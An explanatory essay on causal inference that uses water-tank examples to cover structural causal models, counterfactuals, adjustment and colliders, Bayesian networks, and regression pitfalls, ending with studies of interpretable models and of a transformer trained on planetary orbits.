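### A structural model of the tank at rest

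At rest the tank holds p/k litres. With a noise term for differences between one day and another, the structural model is

V := p/k + u

where k is 0.1 per minute and u averages zero. The tap has its own equation, perhaps p := 2. The intervention do(p = 3) replaces that equation with p := 3 and leaves the equation for V alone, so the tank settles at 30 + u litres.

This model no longer shows how the water level changes over time. A long hose between the tap and the tank would delay the filling without changing the final level, so the same structural model would describe the tank with or without it. The model also leaves out the process that sets the level. Its equation no longer has separate terms for water coming in and going out, so a reader cannot check that the flows balance.

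Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2014), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, worked out when this reduction is legitimate. Their procedure is easier to see with the two tanks in which the upper one leaks into the lower. At rest, the two differential equations become

0 = p − kV

0 = kV − hW

The modeller labels each equation with the variable whose rate of change it came from, then solves it for that variable. This gives V := p/k and W := kV/h. If the lower tank's leak rate h is 0.2 per minute, the upper tank settles at 20 litres and the lower tank at 10. If someone holds the upper tank at 40 litres, the lower tank settles at 0.1 × 40/0.2 = 20 litres.

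The labels are necessary because other equations also hold at rest. Adding the two lines gives p = hW, so W = p/h also holds for the undisturbed tanks. But a modeller who used W := p/h as the structural equation would wrongly predict that the lower tank stays at 10 litres while someone holds the upper one at 40. The prediction fails because the summed equation no longer holds under this intervention, although the equation from dW/dt still does.

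Mooij and colleagues prove that, under certain stability conditions, intervening on the differential equations and then deriving the structural model gives the same result as deriving the model first and then intervening. These conditions require each variable to settle at a single value, whatever its starting point, when all the others are held fixed. The intervened system as a whole must also settle. The causal graph can contain loops. In a row of weights joined by springs, with friction, each weight's resting position depends on its neighbours' positions and theirs depend on its own, so the graph has arrows in both directions between neighbouring weights.

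### Systems that do not reduce to a structural model

The Lotka–Volterra equations do not meet these conditions. The numbers of squirrels and foxes rise and fall forever, so there is no settled state for a structural model to describe. Fixing the number of foxes doesn't help much, because the squirrels then die out, multiply without limit or, at exactly one number of foxes, stay at their starting number.

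Other systems do settle, but at a level that depends on where they started. Suppose a pipe joins two identical tanks at the bottom, and neither has a tap or a leak. Water flows through the pipe until the volumes, V and W, are equal. If the tanks hold 10 litres between them, each ends with 5, and if they hold 16, each ends with 8. The procedure of Mooij and colleagues would give V := W and W := V. These equations correctly predict that holding one tank at 8 litres brings the other to 8, but when nobody intervenes, any pair of equal volumes satisfies them. Replacing the first equation with V := T − W, where T is the starting total, would give the right undisturbed level but the wrong effect of an intervention. If T is 10, holding W at 8 would then put V at 2, but water actually flows through the pipe until V is also 8.

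In *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018) prove that a common chemical reaction has this problem. An enzyme binds a molecule, converts it into a product and is then free again. The total of free and bound enzyme never changes, so the concentrations of the molecule, the product, the free enzyme and the bound enzyme at equilibrium depend on how much enzyme was there at the start. To give the right value for any one of these concentrations when an experimenter fixes the other three, the structural equations must take one particular form. Equations of that form have many solutions when nobody intervenes, so no structural causal model of the four concentrations is complete.

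The causal constraints model, an alternative to the structural causal model, lists for each equation the interventions under which it still holds. For the joined tanks, the volumes satisfy V = W unless someone controls both, and V + W = T unless someone controls either. Such a model can also represent the ideal gas law, which holds under every intervention, but causal constraints models do not yet have a graph that a reader can follow.

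### A counterfactual in three steps

The single tank has a structural model, and answering a counterfactual question with it takes three steps. Suppose that on Monday the tap ran at 2 litres a minute and the tank settled at 23 litres. The counterfactual question is where the tank would have settled that day if the tap had run at 3 litres a minute.

1. Infer the noise from what happened. Since 23 = 2/0.1 + u, Monday's u was 3.
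2. Replace the tap's equation with p := 3.
3. Calculate the volume with Monday's noise still in place. This gives 3/0.1 + 3 = 33 litres.

A causal graph with probabilities gives only the average of 30 litres. It has a distribution of likely volumes for each tap setting, and at 3 litres a minute that distribution is centred on 30 for every day, including Monday. Monday's 23 litres belongs to the distribution for a setting of 2, and nothing in the model links a high value in one distribution to a high value in another. The noise term in a structural causal model provides that link. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this theory, recalled that when he and his colleagues tried replacing conditional probabilities with functions, "suddenly, everything began to fall into place" (quoted by Schölkopf).

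The two kinds of answer can differ greatly. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, repeat an example in which someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip. You guess heads and lose. On average, guessing tails instead of heads has no effect on your winnings. But given that you guessed heads and lost, guessing tails would have won you $10,000.

The figure of 33 litres also depends on how the noise enters the equation. If 3 litres of water lay trapped below the level of the hole on Monday, they would have been there at any tap setting, and 33 is right. If instead the hole was partly clogged, k was 2/23, or about 0.087 per minute, and the tank would have settled at 34.5 litres. Repeated trials could help decide between these explanations, because trapped water would make the volume vary by the same amount at both tap settings, while clogging would make it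 vary one and a half times as much at 3 litres a minute as at 2.

### Two models that no experiment can distinguish

Sometimes even unlimited experiments cannot decide. Bareinboim and colleagues show this with an example about a medical treatment, which works as follows in a slightly simplified form. X is 1 if a patient receives the treatment and Y is 1 if the patient survives. A coin flip decides X. U is a second fair coin, independent of the first, which stands for some unknown feature of the patient. In model A, the equation for survival is

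Y := U

In model B it is

Y := X xor U

where "xor" gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Patient's U | Model A, untreated | Model A, treated | Model B, untreated | Model B, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | dies | dies | dies | survives |
| 1 | survives | survives | survives | dies |

Half of the patients have U = 0 and half have U = 1, so half of the patients survive in each of the four columns. In both models, the survival rate is therefore one half whether everyone or nobody is treated. Setting Y from outside has no effect on X in either model. Without any intervention, both models put a quarter of patients in each combination of treatment and survival. The two models therefore match on all observations and all interventions.

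Suppose a patient took the treatment and died. In model A this patient had U = 0 and would have died anyway, but in model B the patient had U = 1 and would have survived without the treatment. The treatment does nothing in model A, while in model B it saves half of the patients and kills the other half. A randomised trial cannot distinguish the two models because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. Wang and colleagues explain that counterfactual quantities depend on how a person's two possible outcomes are related, which even randomised experiments do not reveal.

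The same construction works for the tank. Suppose that u is as likely to be 3 as −3, and that the noise changes sign at high flow, so the tank settles at 20 + u with the tap at 2 and at 30 − u with the tap at 3. Trials at either setting would give the same results as before, but the counterfactual for Monday would be 27 litres instead of 33. Anyone who had looked at the tank would reject this model, because opening the tap does not turn trapped water into missing water. But that judgement relies on knowledge of the process, which the structural equation leaves out and which is often unavailable in medicine.

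### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the coin models are typical. They sort questions into the three layers of Pearl's hierarchy, seeing, doing and imagining, which the tank example called prediction, intervention and counterfactuals. A layer "collapses" into the one below if complete knowledge of the lower layer would determine every answer in the higher one. They prove in the Causal Hierarchy Theorem that a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of containing a layer that collapses.

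The proof first shows that for any model, one can construct another that produces the same passive records but gives different effects of interventions. If the variables in the original model affect each other, for instance, an unobserved common cause can reproduce all of their correlations without any of them affecting another. To separate interventions from counterfactuals, Bareinboim and colleagues then adjust the noise slightly, so that every experimental result stays the same but the relation between a unit's possible outcomes changes. This second step has exceptions. For example, if Y copies X with no noise of its own, experiments are enough to determine all the counterfactuals. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) reach a similar conclusion using a different method. They prove that substantial causal inference without assumptions is possible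 only in a "meager" set of models, a mathematical term for a set that is negligibly small in a certain sense.

The two genes that passive recordings could not tell apart were therefore a typical case, and no algorithm can solve the problem from such recordings alone. A larger neural network trained on more hospital records would estimate the layer of seeing more precisely but would still not determine the layer of doing. Bareinboim and colleagues note that causal learning remains possible, since a researcher can add an experiment or an assumption about the graph.

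The theorem also concerns exact answers, and data from a lower layer can still narrow the range of possible answers to a higher-layer question. Suppose that 80 per cent of treated patients and 30 per cent of untreated patients survive in a randomised trial. Then at least 50 per cent of patients would survive with the treatment but die without it, although nobody can identify which ones. In the coin models the two survival rates are equal, so this lower bound is zero and the trial cannot show whether the treatment saves anyone.

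### Confounders, colliders and adjustment

A causal graph is often enough to estimate the effect of an intervention from observational data. The usual obstacle is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. Bareinboim and colleagues give an invented example in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Most of the resistant patients, and none of the others, have high blood pressure. Doctors give a drug to 90 per cent of patients with high blood pressure and to 10 per cent of the rest. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all others die. Without it, 70 per cent of resistant patients and 30 per cent of the others survive.

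If everyone took the drug, only the resistant quarter of patients would survive, compared with 40 per cent if nobody took it. The hospital's records still make the drug look excellent, with about 74 per cent of treated patients surviving and only 32 per cent of untreated ones, because doctors gave it mainly to people who were likely to do well anyway.

An analyst who has never heard of the resistance can still get the right answer by adjusting for blood pressure. The formula is

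P(Y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(Y | x, z) P(z)

Here z is a blood-pressure group. The analyst finds the survival rate among patients who received treatment x in each group, then averages these rates, weighting each by the group's share of all patients rather than its share of those who received x.

| | High blood pressure (23.75% of patients) | Normal blood pressure (76.25%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
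| Survival with the drug | 100% | 1.6% | 25% |
| Survival without it | 70% | 30.7% | 40% |

The averages equal the survival rates under the two interventions. The table also shows that the doctors were right to be selective, because about 44 per cent of patients survived under their actual choices, a higher rate than if they had treated everyone or nobody.

The back-door criterion specifies which variables to adjust for. A path in the graph is any chain of arrows between two variables, followed in either direction. A back-door path from the treatment to the outcome starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment. In the example, it runs from the drug back to blood pressure, then back to resistance and forward to survival. The adjustment variables must block every such path, and none of them may be an effect of the treatment. Holding blood pressure fixed blocks the path in the example, because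 resistance affects the doctors' choice only through blood pressure.

Adjusting for every available variable can create a bias that was not there before, because some of the variables may be colliders. A collider is a variable on a path with arrows pointing into it from both sides. The volume in the tank is a collider, because both the tap p and the noise u affect it. Suppose that the tap setting varies from day to day independently of u, and that an analyst looks only at days when the tank settled at 30 litres. If the tap was at 3 on one of those days, u was 0, and if it was at 2, u was 10. Among the selected days, a lower tap setting always goes with a higher u, although neither affects the other. A collider blocks a path until someone adjusts for it, which opens the path.

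Adjustment also fails when no measured variable would block the path. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models with the same graph, in which X affects Y and a hidden variable affects both. The models produce identical records, but setting X to 1 makes Y equal to 1 with probability 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other. X always equals the hidden variable in the records, whereas an intervention creates cases in which the two differ. In some other graphs with hidden causes, the effect can still be estimated. If X affects Y only through a measured intermediate variable, and the hidden cause does not affect that variable directly, the analyst can estimate the two stages separately and combine them. Pearl's do-calculus is a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain "do". If the effect can be calculated from the graph and the available data, some sequence of these rules leads to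 the formula.

### A simulated drug study

Van Aalst and colleagues show what happens when a modeller chooses inputs by how well they fit. They simulated data on a drug that lowers blood pressure, with X for the dose and Y for the pressure. There were three other measured variables:

- A affects the dose and has no other connection to the pressure.
- B also affects the dose, and shares an unobserved cause with the pressure.
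- C is a collider. One unobserved cause affects both C and the dose, and another affects both C and the pressure.

They then used linear regression to predict blood pressure from different sets of inputs. With the dose and B as inputs, the regression recovered the true effect, because holding B fixed blocks the back-door path. With the dose alone, the path through B stayed open and the drug appeared to raise blood pressure. With all four inputs, including the collider, the drug again appeared to raise blood pressure, even though this regression fit the data best.

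The collider C improves the fit because it carries information about the unobserved cause of the pressure, which helps predict a patient's pressure from the records. But among patients with the same value of C, the two unobserved causes are no longer independent. Patients on a high dose then tend to differ from the others in the unobserved cause of pressure, and the regression's estimate of the drug's effect includes the resulting difference in pressure.

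Van Aalst and colleagues put the estimated dose effects into a Windkessel model, which describes the arteries as an elastic reservoir that blood enters from the heart and leaves through the resistance of smaller vessels. In its simplest form, its equation is the same as the leaking tank's. The estimated effect changed the resistance, much as plugging the hole changes k. When they simulated a sudden increase in dose, the model based on the dose and B followed the true fall in pressure, while the model based on the collider set predicted a rise. Both models used the same physical equation, so the error came entirely from the choice of regression inputs.

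This simulation was designed to make the best-fitting set a bad one, so it shows that the mistake is possible but not how common it is. The usual safeguard, testing the regression on new patients, would not have caught the mistake, because new patients from the same population would have the same hidden causes and the collider would help to predict their pressure too.

### The graph as an assumption

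All of these corrections depend on the graph being right, and an analyst who draws the wrong one will adjust for the wrong variables. Jakobsen (2021) argues in *Causality and Generalizability* that nobody can infer causal effects from observational data without "unfalsifiable causal assumptions". His example is the regression equation Y = γX + ε. As a statistical model, it only describes how X and Y occur together, even though it looks like a process that takes X, multiplies it by γ and adds some noise. Replacing the equals sign with := turns it into a causal model without adding any evidence.

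A causal graph at least makes its assumptions visible. An analyst who adjusts for age and income and calls the result an effect also assumes that there are no other confounders, but usually without drawing a graph. Wang and colleagues compare structural equations and causal graphs with the potential-outcomes framework, which gives each person one outcome with treatment and one without. Each framework needs some version of the assumption about confounders. The strongest claims in a graph are its missing arrows. Each one means the analyst has assumed there is no direct effect or no hidden common cause, and a colleague who knows the subject can point to it and object.

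Some of these claims can also be tested. In a model with independent noise terms, each variable is independent of everything except its own effects, once its parents are fixed. Suppose the tap varies and there is some noise at each stage of the two-tank system. On days when the upper tank holds the same volume, the tap setting should then give no further information about the lower tank. If it does, the graph is wrong. Some of the tap water may be splashing past the upper tank, for example. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because several graphs can fit the same data equally well. Van Aalst and colleagues add that two effects may cancel out and hide a real connection, and that an expert's wrong assumption can exclude the true graph without any sign of this in the data.

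An experiment can test much more than passive records can. Someone who doubts the arrow from the tap to the tank can turn the tap and see whether the tank changes. Jakobsen's word "unfalsifiable" therefore fits causal claims better when an analyst has only passive records than when the analyst can intervene. It also fits counterfactuals, since no experiment could distinguish the coin models.

Even an experiment requires variables that can be set in a definite way. Wang and colleagues mention the effect of obesity on heart disease as a standard example of an ill-defined question. Diet, exercise, surgery and illness can all change a person's weight, but they may affect the heart differently. Adding 6 litres to the total of two tanks without specifying which tank is ambiguous in the same way. An arrow from "obesity" to "heart disease" is easy to read, but it does not correspond to any single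 intervention. A structural causal model takes its variables as given, and finding suitable variables in raw data such as images is a separate problem.

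## Probabilistic graphical models and regression

A causal graph can still be useful when nobody is willing to say that its arrows stand for causes. Read purely as a description of probabilities, it is a probabilistic graphical model. The most common kind is the Bayesian network, which gives each variable a table of probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the entries gives the joint distribution, the probability of every combination of all the variables:

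P(x_1, ..., x_n) = P(x_1 | pa_1) × ... × P(x_n | pa_n)

Here pa_i stands for the values of the parents of x_i.

Suppose that the caretaker of the tank notes four yes-or-no facts each day: whether the hole is clogged (C), whether the tap is wide open (T), whether the level is high (L) and whether an alarm is sounding (S). The hole and the tap both have arrows to the level, and the level has an arrow to the alarm, so

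P(C, T, L, S) = P(C) P(T) P(L | C, T) P(S | L)

The hole is clogged on 10 per cent of days and the tap is wide open on 20 per cent. The alarm sounds on 95 per cent of days with a high level and 2 per cent of the others. The remaining table is for the level:

| Hole | Tap | Probability of a high level |
|---|---|---|
| clear | normal | 0.05 |
| clear | wide open | 0.90 |
| clogged | normal | 0.90 |
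| clogged | wide open | 1.00 |

These tables contain eight numbers. Without the graph, the caretaker would need 15, one for each of the 16 combinations except the last, which can be calculated because the probabilities add up to 1. The difference grows quickly with the number of variables. For 30 yes-or-no variables with at most three parents each, a network needs at most 240 numbers, while the full list has more than a billion.

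### What a reader can inspect

A reader can check each row of a probability table separately. If one row gives a 90 per cent chance that a clogged hole raises the level, a plumber who thinks this is too high can compare it with the records and correct it without changing the other rows.

As in a causal graph, a missing arrow is also a claim. This graph has no arrow from the hole to the alarm, so the two are independent once the level is known. Someone who has already read the gauge learns nothing more about the hole from hearing the alarm.

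A reader can also follow how evidence changes a belief. Before any evidence, the probability of a clog is 10 per cent. The alarm raises it to 30 per cent. If the caretaker then reads the gauge and finds the level high, the probability becomes 32 per cent. The level would be high on about 290 of 1,000 days: 36 with a clear hole and a normal tap, 162 with only the tap wide open, 72 with only the hole clogged, and 20 with both. The hole is clogged on 92 of the 290. If the caretaker then notices that the tap is wide open, 182 days remain, with a clog on 20 of them, so the probability falls back to 11 per cent. The open tap accounts for the high level, which leaves little reason to suspect the hole. This effect is called explaining away, and it happens because the level is a collider.

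Such a trail is harder to follow in a network with hundreds of variables and many crossing paths, though each table is just as readable.

### The same probabilities with the arrow reversed

None of this arithmetic depends on what causes what. Imagine two buildings, each with a pump and a tank. A is 1 when the pump is running and B is 1 when the tank is full. In the first building, the pump fills the tank. It runs half the time, so P(A=1) = 0.5, and the tank is full with probability 0.8 when the pump is running and 0.2 when it is not. The joint distribution is

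| | Tank full (B=1) | Tank not full (B=0) |
|---|---|---|
| Pump running (A=1) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Pump off (A=0) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

In the second building, the pump fills a spare tank elsewhere, and an unreliable float switch starts the pump when the first tank is full, so the arrow runs from B to A. The first tank is full half the time, and the pump runs with probability 0.8 when that tank is full and 0.2 when it is not. Multiplying these numbers gives the same four entries.

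Then somebody fills the tank with a hose, which is the intervention do(B=1). In the first building this does not affect the pump, so P(A=1) stays at 0.5. In the second it triggers the float switch, and P(A=1) rises to 0.8. An analyst who had years of records from both buildings but did not know the plumbing could not tell which building was which.

Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences. If the tables may contain any numbers, equivalent graphs can also represent the same joint distributions, so passive data cannot distinguish them. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl found in 1990 that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same v-structures, which a reader can check by eye. Jakobsen defines a v-structure as three variables in which one is the child of two that are not connected to each other.

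The chain from tap to level to alarm has no v-structure, so it is equivalent to the reversed chain and to a graph in which the level has arrows to both the tap and the alarm. All three graphs imply only that the tap and the alarm are independent once the level is known.

In the caretaker's full network, however, the arrows from the hole and the tap form a v-structure at the level. Reversing either of them would destroy it, and reversing the alarm's arrow would create new v-structures. No other graph is equivalent to this one, so in principle the records alone determine the direction of every arrow.

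That conclusion assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the recorded ones. Van Aalst and colleagues describe an algorithm, Fast Causal Inference, that does not need this assumption. It returns a diagram called a partial ancestral graph, in which a small circle marks each end of a link that the data leave undecided. For the caretaker's records, the links would have circles at the hole and the tap, since a hidden common cause could produce either link. The arrow from the level to the alarm would remain. Background knowledge can remove some circles. In medicine, for example, researchers can often rule out arrows from a disease to a patient's inherited genetic variants.

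The algorithm still requires faithfulness, the assumption that no two effects cancel so exactly that a real connection leaves no trace in the data. An operator who carefully adjusts a valve to offset a disturbance can routinely violate this assumption.

### A regression slope of zero

Linear regression is an older and much more common statistical model. It predicts an outcome y as a weighted sum of inputs:

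y = b_0 + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + ...

Each coefficient in a linear regression is the difference in the predicted outcome between two cases that differ by one unit in the corresponding input and match on all the others. Few models are as simple to read, but readers can easily take a coefficient to mean how much the outcome would change if we changed that input by one unit, which is often wrong.

Suppose that an operator controls the size of the tank's hole with a valve and wants the level to stay put. Whenever the inflow p changes, the operator sets the leak rate to k = 0.05p. The settled level is then

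V = p/k = p/(0.05p) = 20 litres

At an inflow of 1 litre a minute the valve is at 0.05, at 2 it is at 0.1, and at 4 it is at 0.2. The level is 20 litres every time, so a regression of level on inflow fits perfectly with a slope of zero. If the valve stays at 0.1 while the inflow doubles from 2 to 4, however, the tank settles at 4/0.1 = 40 litres. An analyst might wrongly conclude from the regression that the tap has no effect on the tank.

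Adding the valve setting as a second input does not help. Since p always equals 20k in the records, the formula

V = 20 + a(p − 20k)

fits perfectly whatever number a is. The value that gives the right answer with the valve held at 0.1 is a = 10, but nothing in the data favours it. A clumsier operator would be more useful to the analyst, because small random errors in the valve setting would make the level move and reveal the separate effects of tap and valve.

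Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, argues that this happens throughout the life and social sciences, because control systems, such as thermostats and the regulation of body temperature, hold something constant against disturbances. Variables with a strong causal link can then show no detectable correlation, while variables linked only indirectly can be strongly correlated. If the operator never looks at the tap and adjusts the valve to keep the gauge at 20, the inflow and the valve setting will rise and fall together perfectly, even though the only causal route from one to the other runs through the level, which is correlated with neither. Kennaway concludes that causal methods that require faithfulness do not apply to such systems.

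Even a correct coefficient may hold only locally. Each extra litre a minute raises the level by 10 litres with the valve at 0.1, but by only 5 with the valve at 0.2. In *Causality from the Point of View of Statistics*, Ferreira (2019) jokes about a "law of universal regression", the belief that a single weighted sum can stand in for almost any relationship. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes the statistician's similar complaint that journal articles reached wrong conclusions by "waving the 5% significance level without knowing whether the model fit the data".

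Ferreira nevertheless argues that regression can be causal. Experimenters have used it legitimately to estimate effects for some 200 years, and Gauss applied it to the orbits of planets. On this view, a regression is causal only when somebody has stated and defended assumptions about how the data arose, which Ferreira thinks people often fail to do in observational medicine, economics and sociology. This is compatible with Jakobsen's point that the equation alone only describes a distribution. The two differ mainly in how much they expect a statistician to have said before writing down the equation.

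### The Table 2 fallacy

Medical papers often describe the patients in their first table and list the coefficients of a regression in their second. In 2013, Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland coined the term "Table 2 fallacy" for reading every coefficient in the second table as the effect of its variable. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that this fails because all the coefficients come from one model, which adjusts each variable for all the others, and the right adjustment for one variable may be wrong for another.

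The two-tank system, with leak rates of 0.1 above and 0.2 below, shows how large the error can be. Let a tenth of the tap's flow splash past the upper tank and land directly in the lower one, and let rain fall into the upper tank in amounts that vary from day to day. Once both tanks have settled, the lower tank gains 0.1V from above and 0.1p from the splash, and loses 0.2W. Therefore

W = 0.5V + 0.5p

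A regression of W on V and p recovers these two coefficients. The first is a causal effect, meaning that keeping the upper tank 1 litre fuller adds half a litre to the lower one. To estimate this effect, the analyst has to include the inflow, which is a confounder because it feeds both tanks.

An extra litre a minute from the tap adds 5 litres to the lower tank. The extra flow raises the upper tank by 9 litres, which adds 4.5 litres below, and the splash adds the other 0.5. The second coefficient covers only the splash, because the regression compares days with the same volume in the upper tank and so leaves out the tap's effect through that tank. That coefficient looks just like the first, so somebody reading down the column would conclude that the extra flow adds only half a litre to the lower tank.

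It can get worse. If the same rain also falls into the lower tank and nobody records it, the regression becomes

W = V − 4p

Now the tap appears to drain the lower tank. The upper volume V is a collider between tap and rain, so among days with the same V, those with high tap inflow had less rain, and the lower tank holds less water on dry days. The tap's effect is still 5 litres, and a regression of W on p alone would recover it as long as the rain does not depend on the tap.

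The remedy is to fit a separate model for each effect. *Reflection on modern methods* uses the example of cancer patients starting chemotherapy and their risk of a blood clot in a vein. With the right adjustment, the coefficient for chemotherapy may estimate its total effect, but the other coefficients in the model do so only "under extremely restrictive circumstances". To estimate the effect of another variable, an analyst has to return to the causal graph, choose a new set of adjustment variables and fit another regression. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* gives the same warning about confounders. Because confounders affect the treatment, a model that includes the treatment adjusts their coefficients for one of their own effects, as happened with the tap's coefficient.

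A primer for stroke researchers, *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, advises that the other coefficients are not worth reporting. That seems too strict, because an implausible coefficient may be the first sign of a coding error, and readers cannot notice it if the table is missing. But a coefficient is not a property of the world in the way that k is, since the tap's coefficient was 5, 0.5 or −4, depending on the other columns and on where it rained.

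### Experiments on readers of transparent models

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people who only want predictions make better use of a model when they can see inside it. Across four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online predicted the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear regression.

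In the first experiment, 1,250 people were split at random into five groups. Some saw a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Some saw the coefficients and others saw only the prediction. A fifth group had no model. The researchers had constrained the models so that both gave the same rounded predictions for the ordinary apartments, which meant that only the presentation differed. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The average results for ten ordinary apartments were:

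| Model shown | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and the model's | Error in own estimate of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, coefficients visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, coefficients visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, coefficients hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, coefficients hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
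| No model | | | $331,000 |

People who saw the small transparent model were much better at guessing its output, so in that sense they understood it. But they followed it no more closely than people followed the eight-input black box. Seeing the coefficients didn't improve their own estimates either, although having a model helped a great deal. Every group would have done better by copying the model's predictions.

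The researchers also invented an apartment that both models would badly overprice, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The models added $350,000 for each bathroom, which works for ordinary apartments but not for this one. Surprisingly, people who could see the $350,000 coefficient stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw no coefficients. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results.

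In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and the disadvantage of the transparent models disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd apartment, and that guessing the model's output first had anchored them on a high number. So the fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the guessing step and showed half the participants a message about the apartment's unusual combination of rooms. Without the message, the average estimate for the three-bathroom apartment was $1.43 million with visible coefficients and $1.32 million with hidden ones. With the message, both averages were $1.27 million.

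This fits the distraction theory but doesn't prove it. The message told people where to look, which would probably have helped whatever the cause of their mistake, and nobody measured what they were paying attention to. The participants were also members of the public doing a short task, and a property valuer might have used the coefficients differently.

In a later study of a different task, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Half saw plots of how each input, such as temperature or time of day, affected a model's prediction. When participants had to choose whether to use the model, 64 per cent of those who saw the plots did so, against 60 per cent of the rest, a difference well within chance. Letting people adjust the prediction by up to 50 bicycles raised use from 51 to 74 per cent. Average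 errors were slightly lower with the plots, at 109 bicycles against 116. A modest benefit is still possible, because the researchers calculated that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect an effect that small reliably. They also cite earlier studies in which transparent models did increase trust and acceptance, though *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* found no robust gain in trust from interpretability but a larger gain from showing people how the predictions had turned out.

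Employees with experience of the task can make the opposite mistake from the apartment hunters and overrule an interpretable model too often. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, ran a field experiment at a large fashion company whose staff decide how many products to send to each shop. When staff felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from an opaque algorithm than from an interpretable one that performed about as well, and they made better decisions with the opaque one. Interviews suggested that staff overruled the interpretable algorithm because they overestimated how well they understood it. Respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque algorithm, which may also explain some of the difference.

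Written explanations have not done much better than coefficients. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations from a language model made people rely more on an AI's predictions without clearly improving people's average accuracy. Fewer of those who read persuasive explanations beat the AI.

The researchers probably gained the most from the readable coefficients in the apartment study. They designed the three-bathroom trap by looking at the $350,000 coefficient and working out where it would fail, which they say would have been harder with a black-box model. They had time, knew how regression works, and were looking for a mistake.

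## Neural networks: accurate prediction without stated parts

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, and applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing a negative number with zero. Training compares only the network's outputs with the data, so nobody assigns a meaning to any weight or neuron. Many different sets of weights give the same outputs.

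Two very small networks for the tank show this. Each takes the inflow p and the volume V and returns the rate of change, p − 0.1V. Each has two neurons and subtracts the second neuron's output from the first's.

| | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | p | 0.1V | p − 0.1V |
| Network B | p + 0.1V | 0.2V | p − 0.1V |

The two networks give the same output for every inflow and volume, so no data about the tank could distinguish them. In network A the neurons represent the tap and the leak, but in network B the first neuron mixes the two. Suppose a reader assumes that the first neuron in each network represents the tap, and doubles its output weight to model opening the tap twice as far. Network A then correctly returns 2p − 0.1V, while network B returns 2p, which describes a tank with no leak.

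A large network has far more freedom of this kind. With enough data, training might still tend to find an arrangement that matches the real mechanism. Two groups have tested this on planetary orbits, where the mechanism is known.

### A network trained on orbits

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described each planet's path as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This predicted where a planet would be but did not explain why. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law for the force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

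F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did also learns something like Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, the kind of symbol that language models use for pieces of words. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million weights to predict the next token, using 20 billion tokens of this data. On solar systems outside its training data, its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average.

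Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law both predict orbits this well, so accuracy could not show which the network resembled. Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at its inductive bias, or how it extrapolates from a small amount of data. In Newton's physics, a solar system's future is determined by its state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the network had based its predictions on that state, it should also rely on the state when learning something new.

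Their inductive bias probe works as follows for the orbits:

1. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, and calculate it for 100 examples.
2. Train the network a little further on those examples, which researchers call fine-tuning.
3. Record the quantity that the fine-tuned network predicts for other orbits.
4. Start again from the original network with a new quantity, 100 times in all, and see which orbits consistently receive similar predictions.

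The idea is simplest when there are only a few possible states and the invented quantity is a yes or a no. If m(x) is the fine-tuned network's prediction for input x, the probe gives two scores:

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′), given that x and x′ are in the same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′), given that x and x′ are in different states)

R-IB measures whether the network makes the same predictions for inputs in the same state, and D-IB measures whether it makes different predictions for inputs in different states. A network that always outputs "yes" has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero, so a good network needs high scores on both. Orbits have a continuous range of states, so Vafa and colleagues compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input. The transformer did poorly, often making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and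 different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

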